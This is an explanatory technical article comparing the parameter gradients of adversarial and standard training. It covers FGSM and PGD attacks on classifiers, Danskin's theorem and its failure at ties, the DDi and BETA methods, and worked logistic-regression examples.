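# How adversarial training changes parameter gradients compared with standard training

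## The two training problems and the gradient each one uses

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, keep the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberately harmful change to its input. Standard training fits the model to the data as they are. Adversarial training first alters every training input, within a fixed limit, to make the model's error as large as possible, and then fits the model to the altered inputs. Both methods use gradient descent. They compute the gradient, which describes how the error would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and move the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The two methods can use the same model, data and optimiser, in which case they differ only in the gradient.

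A small experiment in the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* illustrates why people use adversarial training. A convolutional network trained in the standard way on the MNIST images of handwritten digits misclassified 1.1% of the test images. Its error rate rose to 71% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network with the same architecture that had been adversarially trained misclassified 2.8% under the same attack.

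### The two objectives

Write θ for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the model's prediction on x is bad. Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the N training examples, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. The network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p that sum to one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. For example, if p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Its gradient with respect to the scores is p minus the label vector (1, 0, 0), which is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). This difference is called the residual. Backpropagation, which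 computes derivatives from the network's output back to its input, starts from the residual and multiplies it by the derivatives of the scores, so the residual scales every gradient of the loss. A confident and correct prediction has a residual near zero and therefore contributes almost nothing to the update.

Computing the average over the whole training set for every update would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a small random subset B, the mini-batch, averages the gradients over it, and takes a step of size η (the learning rate) against that average:

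θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the examples i in B

"The size of the gradient" can mean the norm of one example's gradient or the norm of the average over the mini-batch, and the two can differ. If a mini-batch has two examples with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each example's gradient has norm 3, but the mini-batch gradient has norm zero.

Adversarial training changes one thing in the objective. Each example gets its own perturbation δᵢ, and the loss that counts is the largest one within reach:

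minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

The perturbation ball is the set of permitted δ, and the budget ε is its radius. The inner maximisation is the search over δ, and the outer minimisation is the search over θ. The worst-case input is the input at which the inner search ends, and the robust loss is the loss at that input as a function of θ. The label stays the same because the perturbation is assumed to be too small to change the correct class. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ with full knowledge of the weights.

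Setting ε to zero recovers standard training. For any larger ε, the robust loss is at least as high as the standard loss at the same weights, because δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation. This does not imply that the robust loss has a larger gradient, since one function can lie above another and still be flatter.

Christian Szegedy and others found that mixing adversarial examples into the training data regularised a network somewhat, but each example took a lot of computation because it required solving a constrained optimisation problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later replaced that optimisation with a one-line formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and trained on an equal mix of the loss at the clean input and the loss at the perturbed one. The error rate of the paper's MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4%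 to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the minimax objective above central to adversarial training. The objective comes from robust optimisation, where such formulations go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed inputs alone.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes the method as the de facto approach to training models that resist input perturbations. Results have improved a lot, but the most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is still less accurate on clean images than the best standard model. The 2017 network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models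 with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the same kind of perturbation reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, while the best standard model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Two gradients of one loss

Adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the input. SGD uses the parameter gradient, ∇θ L, to update the weights. The attack uses the input gradient, ∇x L, to find a perturbation. For an image, the input gradient has one number per pixel and colour channel.

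For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, the input gradient has 3,072 entries. The parameter gradient of a WideResNet-34-10, a common architecture in this field, has about 48 million. In a linear model with score w·x, the derivative with respect to the weights w is x, and the derivative with respect to the input x is w. The attack follows the input gradient to raise the loss while the weights are fixed, and the update then steps against the parameter gradient to lower the loss on the resulting input.

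Many statements about "gradient norms" in the literature concern only the input gradient or only the parameter gradient. For instance, plots in the MNIST tutorial show that the loss varies far less with the input after adversarial training than after standard training. This is evidence about the input gradient, not about the size of the parameter gradient. People may confuse the two partly because software can compute both in one backward pass through a network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) saves computation by taking the input gradient from the same pass that it uses to update the weights. It trains on each mini-batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up.

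### Norms, balls and the dual norm

The norm determines which perturbations count as small. The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate, so an L-infinity budget of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε independently of the others. In two dimensions, the perturbations within an L2 budget form a disc, while those within an L-infinity budget form a square.

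The usual perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, and 0.5 for L2. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, three and a half times the L2 budget. Bunzel therefore treats the L2 setting as the weaker threat.

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is nearly linear in δ. L(θ, x + δ, y) is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so the attacker wants the δ in the ball that has the largest inner product with g. The dual norm of g measures how large that product can get. It is the largest inner product of g with any vector whose original norm is at most one.

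- In the L-infinity ball of radius one, each coordinate can be anything between −1 and 1, and the best choice is (1, −1). The inner product is 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute coordinates, which is the L1 norm of g.
- In the L2 ball of radius one, the best choice points along g itself, at (0.6, −0.8). The inner product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the L2 norm of g.

L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is dual to itself. Within a ball of radius ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. In two dimensions the norms 7 and 5 are close, but the gap can widen with dimension. If all n coordinates of g have the same magnitude m, the L1 norm is nm and the L2 norm is only √n·m. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, arguing that in a linear model with thousands of inputs, many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

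### FGSM and PGD

FGSM is the L-infinity half of that calculation turned into an attack. It computes the input gradient once, at the clean input, and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The corresponding one-step attack for an L2 ball moves along the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

x' = x + ε · ∇x L(θ, x, y) / ‖∇x L(θ, x, y)‖₂

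For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, the FGSM formula gives the exact worst case. For a deep network, the formula relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which can be inaccurate even well inside the ball. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to a stronger attack.

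The stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting is really an ascent. It takes K smaller steps of size α, recomputes the input gradient g at the current point x + δ each time, and brings δ back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity ball one step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

where clip cuts each coordinate off at the limits. For an L2 ball it is

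δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, followed by δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

The L2 projection leaves δ unchanged if it is inside the ball and otherwise shrinks it to length ε, keeping its direction. Suppose g is fixed at (3, −4), with ε = 1 and α = 0.5, and δ starts at zero. The L-infinity attack moves δ to (0.5, −0.5), then to the corner (1, −1), where it stays. The L2 attack moves δ to (0.3, −0.4), then to (0.6, −0.8) on the boundary. A third step takes it to (0.9, −1.2), and the projection returns it to (0.6, −0.8). In a real network g changes from step to step, which is why the attack takes several steps. FGSM is the special case of one L-infinity step with α = ε, starting from zero.

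Both versions discard the length of the input gradient and keep only a direction. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain that the raw gradient at the training examples themselves is typically too small for efficient progress. They also describe the two versions as a single rule, which takes the step of norm α that most increases the linearised loss. The versions differ only in which norm they use.

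On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a random starting point in the ball, using seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and a budget of 8 levels. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because a deep network's loss has many local peaks as a function of its input. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar loss values. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would not find a much higher loss, though it cannot exclude a rare, much higher peak.

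### One step of adversarial training

Put together, a single update runs as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of inputs and labels, exactly as in standard training.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each input, which yields one perturbation δᵢ per example.
3. Freeze the perturbations. From here on the software treats each δᵢ as a constant, although it came out of a calculation that involved the weights (Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions).
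4. Compute the loss at the perturbed inputs and backpropagate to the weights. The result is the average of ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the batch.
5. Take an SGD step against that average, discard the perturbations, and draw the next batch.

Only steps 2 and 3 are new. The optimiser usually stays the same as well. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names SGD as the default choice for adversarial training. Some practitioners add a share of the standard loss to step 4, which tends to help accuracy on clean data. The update then follows a weighted sum of the clean and perturbed gradients.

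The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that a batch with K steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as in standard training. This is a slight overestimate, because an attack step needs only the input gradient. Its backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, while one that computes both input and weight gradients takes about twice as much. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts this way for ten PGD steps and TRADES, a variant of the loss that also compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Each update takes as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, nine times the 3 needed in standard training. By the same count, ten-step PGD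 with the plain objective needs 23, a little under eight times as much as standard training.

Because the attack depends on the current weights, it perturbs the same image differently each time the image is used in training. Adversarial training then updates the weights with a gradient that standard training would not have computed. How does this gradient differ from the standard one in direction and length? If it is larger, is that because the loss is higher at the perturbed input or because adversarial training reaches different weights? How does the choice of norm affect the update, given that L2 and L-infinity attacks perturb the same image in different directions?

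## Why the gradient is taken at the worst-case input, and when that fails

When the software freezes the perturbations before it backpropagates to the weights, it appears to leave something out. The attack computed each δ from the current weights, so a small change in the weights also changes δ. Write f(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on one training example, φ(θ) for its robust loss, and δ* for the worst-case perturbation at θ. The chain rule then gives two terms:

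∇φ(θ) = ∇θ f(θ, δ*) + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δ f(θ, δ*)

Adversarial training computes only the term with ∇θ f. The other term depends on how the attack's perturbation changes with the weights, and computing it would require differentiating through the attack's whole optimisation. A theorem John Danskin published in the 1960s shows that this term is zero under fairly mild conditions, provided there is only one worst-case perturbation.

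### Danskin's theorem

The theorem needs three things:

- The set of allowed perturbations is compact (closed and bounded). Every L2 or L-infinity ball is.
- For each allowed δ, the loss f(θ, δ) is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇θ f(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

The loss does not have to be convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation, which matters because a deep network's loss is neither. Under these conditions the robust loss has a directional derivative in every direction h, meaning a rate at which it starts to change as the weights move from θ along h:

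φ'(θ; h) = max { h · ∇θ f(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser of f(θ, ·) }

If δ* is the only maximiser, the formula reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ f(θ, δ*), which is the ordinary parameter gradient at the worst-case input, with δ* held constant.

The proof for a single maximiser is short. Move the weights by t·h, and let δₜ be a maximiser after the move. The new robust loss is at least the new loss at the old perturbation δ*, and the old robust loss was at least the old loss at δₜ. So the change in φ lies between two changes that each keep the perturbation fixed:

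f(θ + th, δ*) − f(θ, δ*) ≤ φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) ≤ f(θ + th, δₜ) − f(θ, δₜ)

We now divide by t and let t shrink to zero. Because the ball is compact and δ* is the only maximizer, δₜ approaches δ*. Both outer expressions then approach h · ∇θ f(θ, δ*), so the middle one does too.

The extra term is the input gradient multiplied by the change in δ* as the weights change, and the reason it is zero depends on where δ* lies in the ball. If δ* lies inside the ball, the input gradient there is zero, as at any smooth maximum. If δ* lies on the surface of an L2 ball, the input gradient is perpendicular to the surface and δ* can only move along it, so the product is zero. At a corner of an L-infinity ball, δ* does not move when the weights change slightly, as long as no coordinate of the input gradient is zero.

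The function f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with one weight θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, shows two of these cases. At θ = 0.8, the maximiser is δ* = 0.8. The robust loss near there is θ²/2, which has slope 0.8 at that point. Keeping δ fixed at δ* gives the same slope, because the derivative of f with respect to θ is δ. At θ = 2, the maximiser is at the boundary, δ* = 1. The robust loss near there is θ − 1/2, and both calculations give a slope of 1.

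Most image classifiers do not meet the differentiability condition because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on one of these kinks, since they make up a set of measure zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, which replaces the single gradient with a set of generalised gradients.

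### Ties between worst-case inputs

Two perturbations of the same image may both reach the highest loss. Danskin's formula still holds, but the robust loss's directional derivative is then the larger of the two perturbations' directional derivatives, and no single gradient describes how the loss changes in every direction.

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary meant to cover this case. They claimed that if the gradient at any maximiser is nonzero, its negative is a descent direction for the robust loss. Their proof takes the gradient g at the chosen maximiser and applies Danskin's formula in the direction +g. The formula gives the robust loss's directional derivative as a maximum over all maximisers. This maximum is at least g · g, which is positive, so the robust loss rises along +g. They conclude that it falls along −g.

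If the robust loss is smooth and slopes upward along the gradient taken at a worst-case input, it slopes downward in the opposite direction. At a kink, it can rise in both directions. Cevher (2023) gives a simple counterexample in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL. Let f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but |θ| rises whether θ increases or decreases.

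θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so no method could have gone lower. With two weights, the same thing can happen at a point where a descent direction does exist. Suppose two worst-case inputs tie, with parameter gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). The table gives the rate at which each loss changes as the weights begin to move along a given direction.

| Direction of the step | Loss at input 1 | Loss at input 2 | Robust loss |
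|---|---|---|---|
| −g₁ = (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −g₂ = (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Minus the plain average = (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −(0.7 g₁ + 0.3 g₂) = (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A step along −g₁ lowers the loss at the input the attack happened to return but raises the loss at the other input twice as fast. Choosing the other input or training on both with equal weight does not help.

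The last row uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. Its squared length is (3λ − 2)² + (1 − λ)², which is smallest at λ = 0.7. In general, the shortest such vector d has an inner product of at least ‖d‖² with every gradient in the set, so a small step along −d lowers all the tied losses. If d is zero, no direction lowers all of them to first order, and the model's weights are at a stationary point.

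A small step along −g₁ lowers the worst-case loss if g₁ has a positive inner product with the parameter gradient at every other maximiser. The corollary therefore fails only when the gradients at two maximisers are at least 90 degrees apart.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

The mistake stood for about five years in one of the field's most influential papers, until *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) gave a counterexample. In it, a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example raises the robust loss at any learning rate. The paper also proposed a replacement for the usual update, called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

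DDi runs the attack from several starting points to produce M perturbed copies of the mini-batch, and computes a parameter gradient for each copy. It then solves a small optimisation problem with M unknowns to find the shortest weighted average of the M gradients, as in the last row of the table. It rescales this vector to unit length and steps in the opposite direction. The true set of maximisers could be infinite, so the M attacks only approximate it. The method also needs M attacks and M backward passes, where ordinary adversarial training needs one of each.

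Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activation functions in place of ReLU and no BatchNorm, a common layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current mini-batch. Training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. They report that PGD still does better for networks with both ReLU and BatchNorm, which are much closer to what people train in practice, and that current theory cannot explain why.

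The theory might not carry over for several reasons. ReLU breaks the smoothness condition. BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of all the others in the batch, so the inner maximisation no longer splits into a separate problem for each image. Momentum, which Cevher also lists in a later talk as missing from the theory, mixes the current gradient with earlier ones, so a guarantee about the current direction does not cover the step that the optimiser takes. None of these reasons explains why PGD should perform better.

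The method also has a confound, because DDi rescales its gradient to unit length, which changes the length of each update as well as its direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested DDi on text classifiers and found that this rescaling accounted for most of its apparent benefit. On film reviews, a DDi-trained model kept 61% accuracy under a word-substitution attack, against 20% for a standard-trained model. But the DDi model was extremely overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews, which kept the attacker from seeing which word changes were helping. When the attacker rescaled the model's scores to undo the overconfidence, accuracy under attack fell to 23%.

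PGD training with the same gradient rescaling also appeared more robust than it was, with accuracy dropping from 64% to 25%. A plausible explanation is that the residual normally shrinks the gradient as predictions become confident and correct, whereas rescaling keeps every step at full length, so confidence keeps rising. DDi may still have had a real advantage. With five attack steps per example instead of three, its accuracy was 31% after the correction, compared with 27% for ordinary PGD training with five steps and no rescaling. But the DDi figure varied by several points between runs, so this is weak evidence.

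### How much do ties matter?

Under Danskin's conditions, weights drawn at random have zero probability of producing an exact tie between worst-case inputs with conflicting parameter gradients. The conditions make the robust loss locally Lipschitz, which means that its rate of change is bounded near any given point, and such functions are differentiable at almost every point. Wherever the robust loss is differentiable, all its maximisers must share the same parameter gradient.

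Unlike a random draw of weights, gradient descent tends to head towards ties, because it lowers the highest loss until another loss matches it, just as minimising |θ| leads to the kink at zero. With a finite learning rate, a near tie is enough for a step to raise the robust loss. In the two-weight example, suppose that the loss at input 1 is 0.01 higher than the loss at input 2. A step of size η along −g₁ lowers the robust loss only if η is below 0.005. With η = 0.1, the loss at input 2 becomes the higher one, and the robust loss rises by 0.19.

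Near ties between perturbations seem to be common. By restarting PGD, Mądry and colleagues found perturbations with similar losses that were about as far apart as random points in the ball and roughly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped along the line between two of them, so they were separate peaks. In the talk mentioned above, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows the same pattern and concludes that optimised perturbations are typically not unique.

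These measurements cover loss values and the distances between perturbations. For a step to move the weights in a direction that increases the robust loss, the *parameter* gradients at those perturbations must also conflict, and two very different perturbations of one image could easily produce similar parameter gradients. Averaging over a mini-batch makes an overall increase even less likely, since falls in the robust loss of other images can outweigh a rise in one.

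Training can still make progress when some steps raise the robust loss. Suppose the two losses in the two-weight example are exactly θ₁ and −2θ₁ + θ₂, and both start at zero. Each step goes against the gradient at the current worst-case input, starting with g₁, at a learning rate of 0.5. The path crosses the kink repeatedly, but the robust loss gradually drifts downwards. The first step raises it from 0 to 1, and the next nine take it to 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and then −0.5.

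Subgradient theory predicts this for convex functions. A small enough step against the gradient at any maximiser brings the weights closer to every point where the robust loss is lower, even if the step raises the robust loss. For example, the first step above raised the robust loss by 1, but it moved the weights from a distance of 3.16 to 3.04 from the point (−1, −3), where the robust loss is −1. So training does not need a descent direction at every step. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so this is an analogy rather than a proof, but it fits Cevher's remark that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

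### When the attack stops short of the maximum

The theorem also assumes that the attack has found a true maximiser, which PGD on a deep network does not guarantee. Maini and colleagues note that Danskin's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, although the method works well in practice. This seems a more serious gap than ties, because an attack that stops at a lower local maximum can send the update in the wrong direction even when there are no ties.

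Suppose the attack returns a perturbation with loss 1.0 and parameter gradient (1, 0), but misses one with loss 1.2 and gradient (−2, 1). A step of size 0.1 against the returned gradient lowers the loss at the returned perturbation to 0.9 but raises the true robust loss from 1.2 to 1.4. A smaller learning rate only makes the rise smaller. The same thing would happen at slightly different weights, so this failure is not limited to a set of weights with measure zero.

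Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that set. If that local peak has no ties, a small gradient step lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found, but it does not control the loss at a higher peak elsewhere in the ball. They also observed that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily during training, but this loss was measured at the peaks PGD found, so it could not have revealed peaks that PGD missed. Their restart experiment is better evidence about missed peaks, but similar losses do not imply similar parameter gradients.

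A poor inner solution can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a one-dimensional problem in which the true maximiser is at 1, but 0 also satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum. Taking the parameter gradient at 0 gives a zero update. The function θδ², with δ between 0 and 1 and θ positive, behaves this way. Its derivative with respect to θ is δ², which is 1 at the true maximiser and 0 at δ = 0. An attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there because the input gradient is also zero, which is one reason to start PGD from a random point.

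### Differentiating through the attack

If the attack does not reach a maximum, the extra term in the chain rule need not vanish. One response is to stop pretending that it does. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, treat the attack as a function A(θ) that takes in the weights and returns a perturbation after a fixed number of steps. They minimise f(θ, A(θ)), the loss under the attack as it is actually run, and use its total gradient:

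∇θ f(θ, A(θ)) + (dA/dθ)ᵀ ∇δ f(θ, A(θ))

The function θδ − δ²/2 from earlier shows how differentiating through the attack can improve the gradient. At θ = 0.8, the true gradient of the robust loss is 0.8. Gradient ascent from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.5 reaches δ = 0.4 after one step, where the frozen gradient is 0.4 and the total gradient is 0.6. After two steps, the frozen gradient is 0.6 and the total gradient is 0.75. In this example, the relative error of the total gradient is the square of the relative error in δ, so it shrinks much faster. As the attack converges, both gradients approach 0.8, the value given by Danskin's theorem.

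The extra term could become very large, because each ascent step feeds the perturbation's dependence on the weights into the next step. Fiez and colleagues prove that when the weights change, the perturbation after K steps moves at most (1 + αC)^K times as far as the weights did, where α is the attack's step size and C is a bound on the curvature of the loss. With αC = 0.5, this bound is about 58 for 10 steps and about 11 million for 40. If the loss is concave in the perturbation δ, the bound is only αCK, which is 5 for 10 steps and 20 for 40. If the loss is strongly concave in δ, the bound does not grow with K.

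A deep network's loss is not concave in its input, so only the exponential bound is available. Fiez and colleagues therefore measured the norm of the total gradient at several points while training a small convolutional network on MNIST, using attacks with different numbers of steps. The norm did not grow exponentially with the number of steps at an attack step size of either 4 or 1, so the bound seems to be far too loose for this network.

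The same network became more robust when they trained it with the total gradient than with the frozen one. They used 10 attack steps in training, then tested the network against gradient ascent and attacks based on the Adam optimiser. They report that the total gradient takes at most twice as much computation as running the attack and evaluating the loss. They also prove that, if the loss and the attacks are smooth, SGD on this objective reaches an approximately stationary point, even when several attacks tie for the highest loss and the update uses the gradient from only one of them. This extends the reassuring result about zigzagging from convex functions to a class of non-convex ones.

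The smoothness condition rules out PGD, because projection onto the ball introduces kinks. The experiment therefore used plain gradient ascent with no projection or sign function, so it had no fixed perturbation budget. For the usual L-infinity attack, differentiating through the steps would not change the update. The sign function is flat except at zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the extra term disappears whether or not the attack has converged. An L2 attack rescales the input gradient instead of taking signs, so the extra term can remain.

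### Is cross-entropy the right loss to maximise?

We have assumed so far that the attack should maximise the same loss that training minimises. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. People care about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This error has no useful gradient, so both the attack and the weight update use cross-entropy as a surrogate. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so a weight update that lowers it also limits the error. But an attack that raises this bound may not raise the error itself, so cross-entropy is not a sound surrogate for the attack.

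Suppose there are four classes, the first of which is correct, and one perturbation gives the probabilities (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) while another gives (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0). Only the second causes a misclassification, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first because its loss is higher (1.35 versus 0.71). The parameter gradient is then computed at an input that the model still classifies correctly, and the adversarial example contributes nothing to the update.

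Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA (best targeted attack). For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the correct class's score, so ten classes require nine searches per image. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference between the two scores. If the search is exact, this perturbation causes a misclassification when the difference is positive; otherwise, no perturbation in the ball gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. The weight update still minimises cross-entropy, but at the input BETA chose.

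BETA works well as an attack. With 30 steps, it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's accuracy estimate on each of nine strong CIFAR-10 models. As a training method, it helps mainly late in training. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, where robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.9% at the best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last one after PGD training, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% after BETA training. The two methods produced about equally robust networks at their best checkpoints, which suggests that the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error does little harm up to that point.

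BETA also lacks the justification that Danskin's theorem provides for freezing the perturbation. Its perturbation maximises a difference between scores, while the update differentiates cross-entropy, so the extra term in the chain rule may be nonzero even if the attack is perfect. The training algorithm omits that term anyway. This mismatch disappears with only two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the difference between the two scores, and any perturbation that maximises one also maximises the other.

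## Logistic regression: the gradient worked out exactly

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. It makes a good first comparison of the two kinds of training because the inner maximisation has an exact solution, so nothing depends on how well an attack searches. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, the score is w·x, and the model gives the correct class the probability σ(y w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Cross-entropy then becomes

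L(w, x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The product y w·x is the margin. It is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the loss falls as it grows.

### The robust loss

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ and has no other effect on the loss. Within a ball of radius ε, w·δ can take any value between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. A search over hundreds of pixels therefore reduces to picking one number from an interval. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that for any convex loss of a linear score, the maximum is at one of the interval's two ends. Logistic loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖*:

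robust loss = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖*))

Call y w·x − ε‖w‖* the robust margin. It is positive exactly when no perturbation in the ball can change the predicted class.

For an L-infinity ball, ‖w‖* is the L1 norm and the worst perturbation is −εy sign(w). FGSM finds this perturbation in one step. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) that the extra steps of PGD therefore gain nothing in a linear model.

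Goodfellow and colleagues derived the L-infinity version of this loss, though their printed formula also multiplies the norm by y, which is correct only when y = +1. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, it misclassified 99%, so ε‖w‖₁ was larger than the margin of almost every image.

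### The gradient for an L-infinity ball

The parameter gradient in standard training is −σ(−y w·x) y x. The factor σ(−y w·x) is the probability the model gives to the wrong class, which is the size of the residual.

In adversarial training, we take the same gradient at the worst-case input, x − εy sign(w), with the perturbation held constant. Since y² = 1, this gives

∇w = −s (y x − ε sign(w)), where s = σ(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁))

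Differentiating the robust loss directly gives the same result, as Danskin's theorem predicts.

Adversarial training makes the residual s larger, because s then depends on the robust margin instead of the ordinary one. It also adds the term εs sign(w) to the gradient. In an SGD step with learning rate η, this term moves every weight towards zero by ηεs, regardless of the weight's size.

The formula needs a convention for weights that are zero, where the L1 norm has a kink. Feng and Paudice set sign(0) to 0, as PyTorch does. If all the weights are zero, no perturbation affects the loss. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) therefore use the clean inputs for the first step when they start from zero, so that step is the same as in standard training.

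An appendix to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a different version of the gradient. It fixes ‖w‖* at 1, on the grounds that rescaling the weights does not change the predicted classes. The resulting gradient has the larger residual but no shrinking term, so by that formula every example's gradient would be larger than in standard training. But rescaling the weights does change the loss, and ordinary training does not fix their norm.

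### One gradient that grows and one that shrinks

With the shrinking term included, the gradient can change in either direction. Both examples below have the label y = +1.

| | w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), ε = 0.3 | w = (0.1, 0.1), x = (1, 1), ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Robust margin | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Residual, standard | 0.182 | 0.450 |
| Residual, adversarial | 0.354 | 0.495 |
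| Worst-case input | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Gradient norm, standard | 0.204 | 0.637 |
| Gradient norm, adversarial | 0.377 | 0.070 |

With w = (2, −1), the attack almost doubles the residual and shortens the input only slightly, from 1.118 to 1.063, so the gradient norm rises by 85%. The gradient also turns by about 22 degrees, enough that an adversarial step reduces ‖w‖₁, whereas a standard step increases it. The standard step increases the first weight twice as fast as it moves the second towards zero, while the adversarial step moves the second weight slightly faster than the first.

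With w = (0.1, 0.1), the perturbation nearly cancels the features. The input shrinks to a tenth of its length while the residual stays close to one half, so the gradient norm falls by 89%. Adversarial training therefore does not always produce larger parameter gradients than standard training, even for logistic regression with an exact attack.

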